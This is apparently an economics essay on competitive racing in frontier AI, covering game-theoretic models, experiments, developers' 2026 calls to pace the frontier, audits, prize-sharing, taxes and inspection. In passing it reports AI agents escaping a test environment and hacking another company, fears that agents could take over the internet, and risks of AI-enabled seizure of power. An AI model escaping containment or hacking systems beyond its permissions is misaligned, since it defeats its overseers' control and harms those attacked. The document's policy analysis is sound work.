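The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it as after the rival had chosen the safe one. This looks like retaliation or self-defense, but it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because both players' choices depend on the whole history of the game.

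The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) in an analysis that leaves out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose unsafe. The researchers also turned to these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

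The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because everyone had a rival and the prize never changed. To test that, some participants would have to play alone or for a smaller prize. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the winner. People might take more risks if others shared the harm, or fewer if they felt responsible for those people.

Unlike these players, states and firms decide through boards, ministries and outside advisers, over months or years. They have far more than £2 at stake, and they can negotiate, inspect each other and punish cheating. A laboratory game can't measure how strongly they would react to a rival, but it can test the assumptions about human behavior used in models of a race. In this game, players tended to match each other's risks, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race when they expect their rivals to. Raising the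 maximum penalty from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, which is a modest reason to doubt that developers would slow down just because they would lose more in an accident.

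## Is there a collective case for slowing down?

Competitors will accept a common rule only if each expects to be better off under it. The argument that they would be better off has four premises.

1. If every competitor gets more capable AI later, each loses only its own gain, because nobody falls behind.
2. If one competitor waits while the others go ahead, it loses the shifted wealth as well.
3. A catastrophe would strike every competitor, whichever of them caused it.
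4. Waiting together would reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to make up for the lost gain.

If all four are true, every competitor would gain from a common delay, even if each would lose by waiting alone. If the competitors are evenly matched, the first two follow from the definition of a lead. The third is hard to dispute for human extinction, though a lesser disaster might hurt one country much more than another. The fourth depends on how dangerous AI is and on what people would do with the extra time.

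### Adding danger to the two-country example

In the invented two-country example, each country has wealth of 100, gains 3 from using the AI a year early, and loses 60 if only its rival has it. Suppose that if both get it early, a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of leaving both with nothing. Some people who build AI think the real danger is at least that high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

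Leaving aside the price of the AI, each country that goes ahead has a 90 percent chance of ending up with 103, which is worth 92.7 on average. If both wait, each has 100 unless a catastrophe happens anyway. Waiting together is therefore better if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to below 7.3 percent. In Gan's model, a year's common delay cuts the risk by far more than that, but only because Gan assumes that safety research works well.

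A country that waits alone ends up with at most 40, even if its restraint removes all the danger. The table assumes that each country that goes ahead adds 5 percentage points of risk.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 10% | 92.7 and 92.7 |
| Only one goes ahead | 5% | 154.9 for that country, 38 for its rival |
| Both wait | 0% | 100 and 100 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, waiting alone could make sense only if the risk when both go ahead were above about 61 percent. That could change if a lead were worth much less. For example, if a lone holder took 5 instead of 60, a country that waited alone would have 95, and waiting would be the better choice if it cut the risk by more than 7.6 points.

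If AI carries no danger, each country loses 3 from a common delay and saves only what it would have spent on racing. Money paid to a seller is just a transfer, so the only collective reason to delay is to avoid wasted spending, and much of what AI developers spend isn't wasted.

### How much is safety worth?

The example treats a catastrophe as a loss of wealth, but people value their lives at far more than what they own. US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, as Jones (2025) points out in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*

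At that value, a much smaller cut in risk would justify a common delay. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so at a 4 percent discount rate all future consumption is worth about $1.4 million. An own gain of 3 percent is then worth $42,000, and a delay that costs this much is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a little over 0.4 percentage points, instead of 2.7. (The cut would have to be larger if getting AI early would also save many lives, as Bostrom assumes.)

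People who care a great deal about safety might still race. In the same example, each country would pay 63 percent of its wealth to avoid being the only one without AI. For an American, that would be about $880,000, as much as they would pay to avoid a nearly 9 percent risk of death. A government that expected to lose this much by falling behind could accept a large risk to its citizens' lives and still be acting in their interest.

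Jones also estimates how much a country should spend on making AI safer in the ten years before the danger arrives. He starts by assuming that the risk of extinction is 1 percent, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these estimates. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

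These spending figures look too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. His January 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with one year's cost. If all ten years of costs are counted, 15.8 percent is the right amount for a 10 percent risk, and spending isn't worthwhile below a risk of about 2.4 percent. His broader point still holds if the risk is as high as Hubinger thinks, but not if it is 1 percent.

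No competitor is likely to pay for this much safety on its own, because its rivals would get most of the benefit. Jones says that AI developers' decisions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention.

### Are developers really trapped?

Some people who follow AI closely doubt that competition pushes developers much faster than they should go. Others disagree and think each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already doing.

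On the second view, someone who runs an AI company may reason that a catastrophe would kill them whichever company caused it, while falling a few months behind could bankrupt their own. They therefore take slightly more risk than their rivals, who respond by doing the same, starting from the level of risk that the least worried developers accept. Most company heads wouldn't want a permanent ban, because they expect AI to do more good than harm. But those who thought they were close to superhuman AI would want a year or two for safety testing if their rivals would wait too.

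The doubters reply that AI developers share in both the danger and the benefits, since their executives would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else and would enjoy the same cures. In the doubters' view, most executives want profits and market share, not control of the world. Executives who press ahead do so mainly because they think the danger is small or the benefits are enormous, so the dispute is an ordinary disagreement about facts and values. The doubters accept that competition speeds AI up, but they don't think the best pace for society is much slower than the current one. They also point out that some policies, such as tariffs and export controls, slow AI down and impose costs on the whole world while a few politicians get the credit.

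Sharing the danger gives developers a reason to be careful, but it may not be enough. In the table above, a country that goes ahead adds 5 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything. If its rival waits, that added risk is an expected loss of about 8, compared with the 63 it gains, so it can care fully about its own survival and still race. The doubters would be right if being ahead brought in only a little more than being level, so this argument also depends on how much wealth shifts.

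The doubters also predicted that if developers wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do it alone, they would lobby for rules that held every developer back, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. When the doubters first made this argument, they knew of no such lobbying.

### What developers asked for in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked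 the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

The request was modest, since the signers wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. By one count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

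Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

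He proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Those who believed in a trap expected developers to want about that much extra time.

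*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and provide the power to block unsafe ones.

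In August, OpenAI also asked California to add rules to its AI safety law, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, its global affairs chief asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for international standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support.

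Developers were therefore acting much as the doubters had said they would if they felt trapped. They asked for rules that would bind their rivals and themselves, and they kept building. But it is easy to support a rule in public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lehane writes that OpenAI has supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. A better test of the companies' support would be which bills they lobby for and against in private.

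The timing supports the doubters in one respect, since developers had competed hard for years before they asked for a slowdown. Amodei writes that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Anthropic may therefore not have wanted a slowdown earlier, which would explain why it didn't lobby for one. It changed its mind when AI became more dangerous and extra time became more useful, which is also when the fourth premise would start to be true.

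### Would it be a cartel?

Even if AI were perfectly safe, developers might want to form a cartel, a group of firms that agree to compete less so that they can earn more. In the lottery-like contest described earlier, three equal developers competing for a prize of 100 each spend 22 and expect to gain 11. If they could agree to spend nothing and leave the winner to chance, each would expect to gain 33. A developer's request for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it is afraid of AI.

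Critics made this accusation as soon as Amodei's essay came out. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, was accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", which here means frightening the government into passing rules that favor Anthropic.

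In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, says he believes the concern about safety is real. He adds that slower progress would also solve several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading developers. One likely benefit is that if developers all moved some computing power from research to serving customers, each could earn more without falling behind the others.

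But leading developers would also lose if they slowed down and the makers of cheap open-weight models didn't, because the cheap models would catch up and push prices down. A cartel would therefore want to restrict those models as well, so the accusation is most serious when a proposed rule would restrict them. Lehane says that OpenAI wants frontier safety rules to cover only a handful of well-funded developers, and that the rules shouldn't be used to restrict open models. A cartel would also have little reason to let outsiders watch its research or to let a government block its products. Promises to do so are some evidence of sincerity, although large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones.

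A common delay in AI could be good for the public even if developers ask for it out of self-interest. Like an ordinary cartel, it would harm customers, who would wait longer for better models, but unlike a cartel, it could also spare them a catastrophe. If AI doubles incomes, waiting a year costs people about 2.7 percent of their future consumption, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra safety is worth more than that. The developers' motives still matter when deciding who sets the pace, because companies that profit from the delay might want it to last longer than the public would, or to cover their rivals more strictly than themselves.

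### The leader has more to lose

The example gives both countries the same chance of getting ahead, which real competitors rarely have. Suppose instead that one country is certain to get the AI first if there is a race. It will have 163 if there is no catastrophe, so with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe it can expect 146.7. A delay that removed both the danger and the country's lead would leave it with 100, so it would refuse. Its rival can expect just 36 from the race and would be eager to agree to the delay.

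If exactly one country will win the race, a country that thinks it has more than a 58 percent chance of winning will prefer to race, even if waiting would remove the whole 10 percent risk. The two countries may also disagree about their chances, and if each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, both will refuse to wait.

Competitors could still reach a deal in two ways. The first is for the laggard to pay the leader to wait. The two countries would have a combined 182.7 on average if they raced, and 200 if they waited. If the laggard paid the leader 50, the leader would have 150 and the laggard 50, and both would be better off than in a race.

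The two countries could also delay without changing who is ahead. If both get their AI a year later than planned, the leader keeps its lead and still expects to win. Because the delay removes the danger, the leader's expected payoff rises from 146.7 to nearly 163, and the laggard's from 36 to about 40. Both gain, but the laggard would much rather have the leader stop and let it catch up. So two competitors who agree that they should slow down may still disagree about how to do it.

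Amodei clearly wants the kind of delay that preserves a lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That makes the proposal easier for Americans to accept, but gives China less reason to take part. Chinese developers would be agreeing to stay behind, which would make sense for them only if they thought the danger was serious or got something else in return.

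### Is racing in anyone's interest?

The argument so far assumes that a competitor gains by racing if its rivals wait. Some critics of the race think even this is wrong. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what would be good for them. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't conclude that pulling in a horse is wise just because other cities are doing it.

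She thinks people use the idea of a race to justify putting others at risk, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume their rivals will never stop. Both justifications fail if racing harms the racers. The task would then be to convince competitors that racing is a mistake, which might be easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) turn this idea into a full argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They consider countries that race because each believes the first to build AGI could dominate the others. They start with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and change two of the numbers that rank its outcomes. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

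| What a country gets | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view of the race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After allowing for more danger | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the value of a race from 2 to 1 because a race adds to several separate dangers. Even if researchers make AI obey its owners, somebody could use it to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from building it. Laws and diplomacy could reduce these dangers, but they take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since finding out that a model is unsafe does little good if nobody can stop without losing the race.

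The other change, from 4 to 3, reflects doubts about what the winner gets. AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly weaker. A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's model, or hold the leader back by sabotaging or bombing its data centers. And if AI improved suddenly enough to give one country a huge lead, that country would be more likely to lose control of it.

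In the last row, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing still gives the country a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so with these payoffs racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need a further argument for holding back. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, while a country that races can convince its rival that it must race too. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they don't think any country is certain to do so.

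Their conclusion requires either that a lead be worth much less than in the two-country example or that the danger be much greater. With a 10 percent risk, a country does better by waiting with its rival than by racing alone only if the shifted wealth is below about 8, instead of 60. If the shifted wealth is 60, waiting is better only if a lone racer would face a risk above about 39 percent.

Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who said in August 2026 that it was no longer rational for anyone to do research on making frontier AI more capable. Irving argued that developers weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation was so dangerous and because if one developer stopped, others could more easily follow. Zvi wasn't ready to agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

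Most developers evidently don't share Irving's view, since they say stopping alone would harm them too much. They could be wrong about their own interests, as Grace suggests. But this hardly affects the case for a common delay, because if racing harms the racers, they have even more reason to accept a rule that stops them all.

### What if a worse competitor gets ahead?

Governments worry about who would win if they slowed down. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

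This is a good reason for the United States not to wait alone, which the second premise already accepts, but it isn't an objection to a delay that also binds China. American developers could still slow down together without China for about as long as their lead lasts. But Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind, so that delay would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

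The United States might also be wrong about what China intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing to build AGI. If China still isn't racing, an American race could prompt it to become the rival that Americans fear. But Chinese companies could overtake developers who have stopped even without aiming for AGI, and the government's plans could change during a long delay.

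The harder problem is that a rival might agree to wait and then cheat. In the two-country example, suppose a common delay would remove the 10 percent risk if both countries kept their word, but the rival might secretly go ahead and take 60. Ignoring any danger the cheater creates, a country should join only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 12 percent. If the delay would only halve the risk, the limit is 4 percent.

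People who think a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe will demand even more certainty. They value being overtaken at 0 instead of 40, which lowers the limit from 12 percent to about 7, even if waiting removes all the danger. A government can therefore believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to sign, because it doesn't trust its rival enough or can't check what its rival is doing.

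## Which measures would weaken the incentive to race?

A measure can slow a race by making a lead less valuable or by holding every competitor to the same slower pace. In the two-country example, each country would pay 63 for early AI, and 60 of that is shifted wealth. Shrinking the 60 would make both countries want early AI less. A rule that binds them both may leave them wanting it as much as before, so somebody has to enforce the rule. Many useful safety measures do neither, so they don't slow the race.

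Gan's model of three racing developers allows a rough comparison of the measures. Most of the results below are Gan's own, but those for shared prizes and shared ownership follow from his formula for what each developer expects to earn.

| Measure | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| A rule that delays everyone by about 4 months | 25% | 66% |
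| One developer slows to the common rule's pace | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| Every developer gives 25% of its computing power to safety | 75% | 54% |
| Developers split half of the winner's prize equally | 8% | 49% |
| A rule that delays everyone by at most 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| Developers split the whole prize equally | 0.33% | 12% |
| Developers own equal shares of one another | 0.06% | 6% |
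| Developers publish every finding immediately | 0.06% | 6% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures start from the same assumed 75 percent risk as before, so the differences between the rows tell us more than the levels.

### Limits on pace

At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a general power to pace the frontier. The other is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

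A 60-day waiting period would delay dangerous AI by more than 60 days, because it would apply to each new model. But the total delay would still be short, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The project itself estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), which is less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

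In Gan's model, a common delay of four months lowers the risk from 75 to 66 percent. Longer waits would lower it further, but they wouldn't make a lead less valuable, because whoever is ahead stays ahead if every developer waits the same number of days. Each developer would still gain by cheating, or by arguing that its new model isn't "significantly" more capable and needs no wait.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which developers would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggests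 measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI hasn't said where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

Unlike a waiting period, a limit on capability would let rivals catch up, because the leader would reach the limit first and have to stop. A six-month lead would then be worth much less, at least if the limit later rose for everyone at once. If each developer could instead pass the limit as soon as it proved that its safeguards worked, developers would race to prove this. That might be a healthier race, provided the inspectors were hard to fool. Measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, could make them easier to fool, because a developer can make a model better at practical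 tasks without making it better at predicting text.

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over which models are dangerous, because the science of assessing risk is still weak. A cap avoids these disputes by limiting the inputs to research, much as Gan's common rule does. But the cap would have to be tight. In Gan's model, developers must cut research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power to achieve a one-year delay.

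### What can one developer do alone?

Anthropic is trying a short version of its own proposal. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

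In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when they should stop.

But one developer slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less than all of them slowing down together. If one of the three developers in Gan's model slows all the way to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

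With one of the three developers out of contention, each rival has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so it would lose more in a catastrophe. The rivals therefore slow down a little, but they still race each other. By Gan's formula, the restrained developer's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Under a common rule, each of the three would expect more than three times what it gets from racing.

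How rivals respond to a slowdown also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps, a modest slowdown by one developer makes the others speed up.

Amodei believes that competition for recruits spreads good behavior among companies, an effect missing from Gan's model. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". Giving evaluators inside access may be an example, since Altman promised to do so soon after Anthropic did.

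Slowing down sets a company back much more than letting evaluators in. OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the halt came "at a real competitive cost". Recruits would have to care a great deal about pacing for easier hiring to make up for that loss. Anthropic's trial is still useful practice, because it may show how a company can enforce a waiting period on its own researchers before a law requires one.

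### Audits without a speed limit

The main agreement that American developers have signed so far doesn't limit their pace. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

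- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding.

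Gan predicts that the Accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much research to do and gains just as much by finishing first. He then supposes that audits nevertheless push every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The same share under a common rule would lower it to 4.1 percent.

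Part of the benefit disappears because the developers speed up. Safer research makes each month of delay less valuable, so they put 75 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50. Gan finds that if audits make safety research more productive, faster racing similarly cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

The speed-up by developers in his model is probably too large. If they put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, they have none left for customers. In the model they lose no revenue by doing this, because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real developers need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, so they couldn't move nearly that much computing power into research and safety.

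Audits can be worth having without weakening the incentive to race, because even on Gan's figures, a risk of 54 percent is far better than one of 75 percent. Audits could also make a later agreement on pace easier by revealing unreleased progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing such progress helps firms hold back. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish what the auditors find.

Regular meetings between competitors can also break antitrust law. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. The two overlap in practice, since a developer that can't use computing power for research would probably use it to serve customers, which affects both output and prices.

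### Sharing the prize

If the three developers in Gan's model signed a contract to split half of the winner's prize equally, winning would matter only half as much. They would cut research to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 49 percent. The contract would work nearly as well as a rule that delays everyone by up to a year, without anyone having to inspect their research.

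If the developers split the whole prize, the risk falls to 12 percent rather than 6, because each developer still ignores the harm that its speed does to the others. If each developer owned a third of each of the three companies, it would also count every company's losses as its own and choose the same pace as under the common rule.

Developers might all sign such a contract early on, while none of them knows who will win, but one that has pulled ahead would refuse. The contract would also be hard to enforce, because the winner would have to pay after becoming much richer, and perhaps more powerful, than anyone who could make it pay. Customers would also object, because rivals who share their profits have little reason to compete on price. If developers owned equal shares of one another, the arrangement would come close to a merger, which would put frontier AI under the control of a single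 group of shareholders.

Sharing between countries would have to go much further. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a country that could race alone would prefer to wait only if it had to hand back nearly nine-tenths of the 60.

Guaranteed access might be easier to arrange than handing back wealth. A guarantee of the same AI after three months would lower each country's bid to about 16, just as copying after three months did. The US government's temporary cut-off in June shows how unreliable an informal expectation of access is. A guarantee would be more credible if breaking it would harm whoever gave it, as in Leicht's plan for other countries to host American data centers.

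Guaranteed access would do little to slow the existing developers, who compete to be the company that sells the AI. It may help mainly by keeping new competitors out of the race. A group of allies that could rely on American AI would have less reason to spend $500 billion on a frontier model of its own. In Gan's model, a fourth developer would make the race faster and more dangerous.

### Publishing every finding

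Developers could also share their knowledge instead of their profits. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer immediately publishes each discovery about capabilities, so all of them work from the same frontier. In that case, they voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set.

Publishing research removes both reasons to hurry. The first is the chance to win the prize, which speed no longer improves because no developer can get ahead of the others. The second is that each developer ignores most of the danger it adds. When three developers work on separate frontiers, one that does more research gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the added danger. When they share a frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward, but only by a third as much. Its own benefit from speed therefore shrinks in the same proportion as the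 danger it counts, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would.

Firms are reluctant to do research that others can copy. This is usually a problem, but here it is useful because it offsets developers' tendency to ignore the danger to others. The reluctance could still reduce research by more than is good for customers, whom Gan's common rule leaves out.

He gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal.

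- Developers publish late. A discovery that stays secret for three months gives its owner a three-month lead, and in the model that raises the owner's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 39 percent.
- They keep some research private, and can race each other with that.
- Foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

A company can release a model's weights without publishing how to build the next one. Many companies give away older models while keeping their current research secret. Requiring full publication would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a researcher has left something out. Criminals could use the findings too, a danger that Gan's model doesn't include.

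### Taxes and limits on use

Economists usually recommend taxing activities that harm others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might be dangerous. Society learns about the dangers over time, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough, so some industries need tighter limits than others.

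They focus on how quickly firms use a technology, and developers could keep racing to build better AI while regulators restricted its use. But limits on use would affect the race if they covered the uses that make a lead valuable. If 20 of the 60 in the two-country example comes from military force, an effective ban on using the AI in weapons would cut each country's bid to 43, just as complete protection against force did. A limit on AI in hospitals would probably shift little wealth between countries, so it might delay the benefits of AI without weakening the incentive to race.

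A tax's effect on the incentive to race depends on which profits it covers and who receives the money. In Gan's model, an equal tax on all of a developer's profits would change nothing, because it shrinks the rewards for winning and losing in the same proportion. Without a tax, a developer accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. A 50 percent tax on only the winner's prize lowers that threshold to 5.8 percent. If the three developers split that half of the prize instead of paying it to the government, the threshold falls to 4.5 percent, because the losers then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

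A tax on computing power used for research would make faster progress more expensive. Like a cap, it would require inspectors who can tell computing used for research from other computing. A tax in only one country would also give foreign rivals an advantage.

### Can the United States slow down alone?

If China doesn't slow down too, American developers can slow down only while their lead lasts. In Gan's model, using up a four-month lead would leave the risk at 66 percent and using up a one-year lead would leave it at 47 percent. Reducing it to 6 percent would take a delay of more than four years. These figures understate the risk under a domestic slowdown because they exclude the danger from Chinese developers who would still be going at full speed.

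The dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". His September plan included coordination with China, but Lifland notes that he now mentions it only briefly, as if a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Amodei's approach could work without China if a few extra months of research were enough, but nobody has shown that they are.

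The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American diplomats would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The project and others have drafted versions of such a deal, which the project calls Plan A and Plan S. If negotiations failed and China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the project would fall back on Plan B. American developers would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down.

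Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose its benefits. The first concern also applies to the AI Futures Project, because each month of paused research uses up part of the lead that Plan B depends on. A pause could be well worth it if it brought China into negotiations within weeks, but a year-long pause could eliminate the United States' lead without producing a deal.

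Export controls on chips may lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more time to slow down safely. But they also make being behind worse for China, since it can't simply buy what it lacks, so its government should be willing to spend more to catch up. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The controls could be useful in a negotiation if the United States were willing to relax them in return for inspections.

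### What would an agreement have to check?

Each limit would require a different kind of inspection. Under Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know which model a company's researchers are using from day to day. Under OpenAI's limits, they would have to test models that nobody outside the company has seen. A cap on research would require them to count chips and find out what they are used for. Large data centers are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve customers one hour and run experiments the next.

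Small amounts of cheating could matter. Suppose the three developers in Gan's model all agree to the common rule, but one secretly raises the share of its computing power used for research from 0.06 percent to about 3 percent. By his formulas, it would finish more than two and a half years before the others and have an 85 percent chance of winning the prize. It could expect to earn about 70 percent more than by following the rule. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that the developer was using 3 percent of its chips in breach of the rule.

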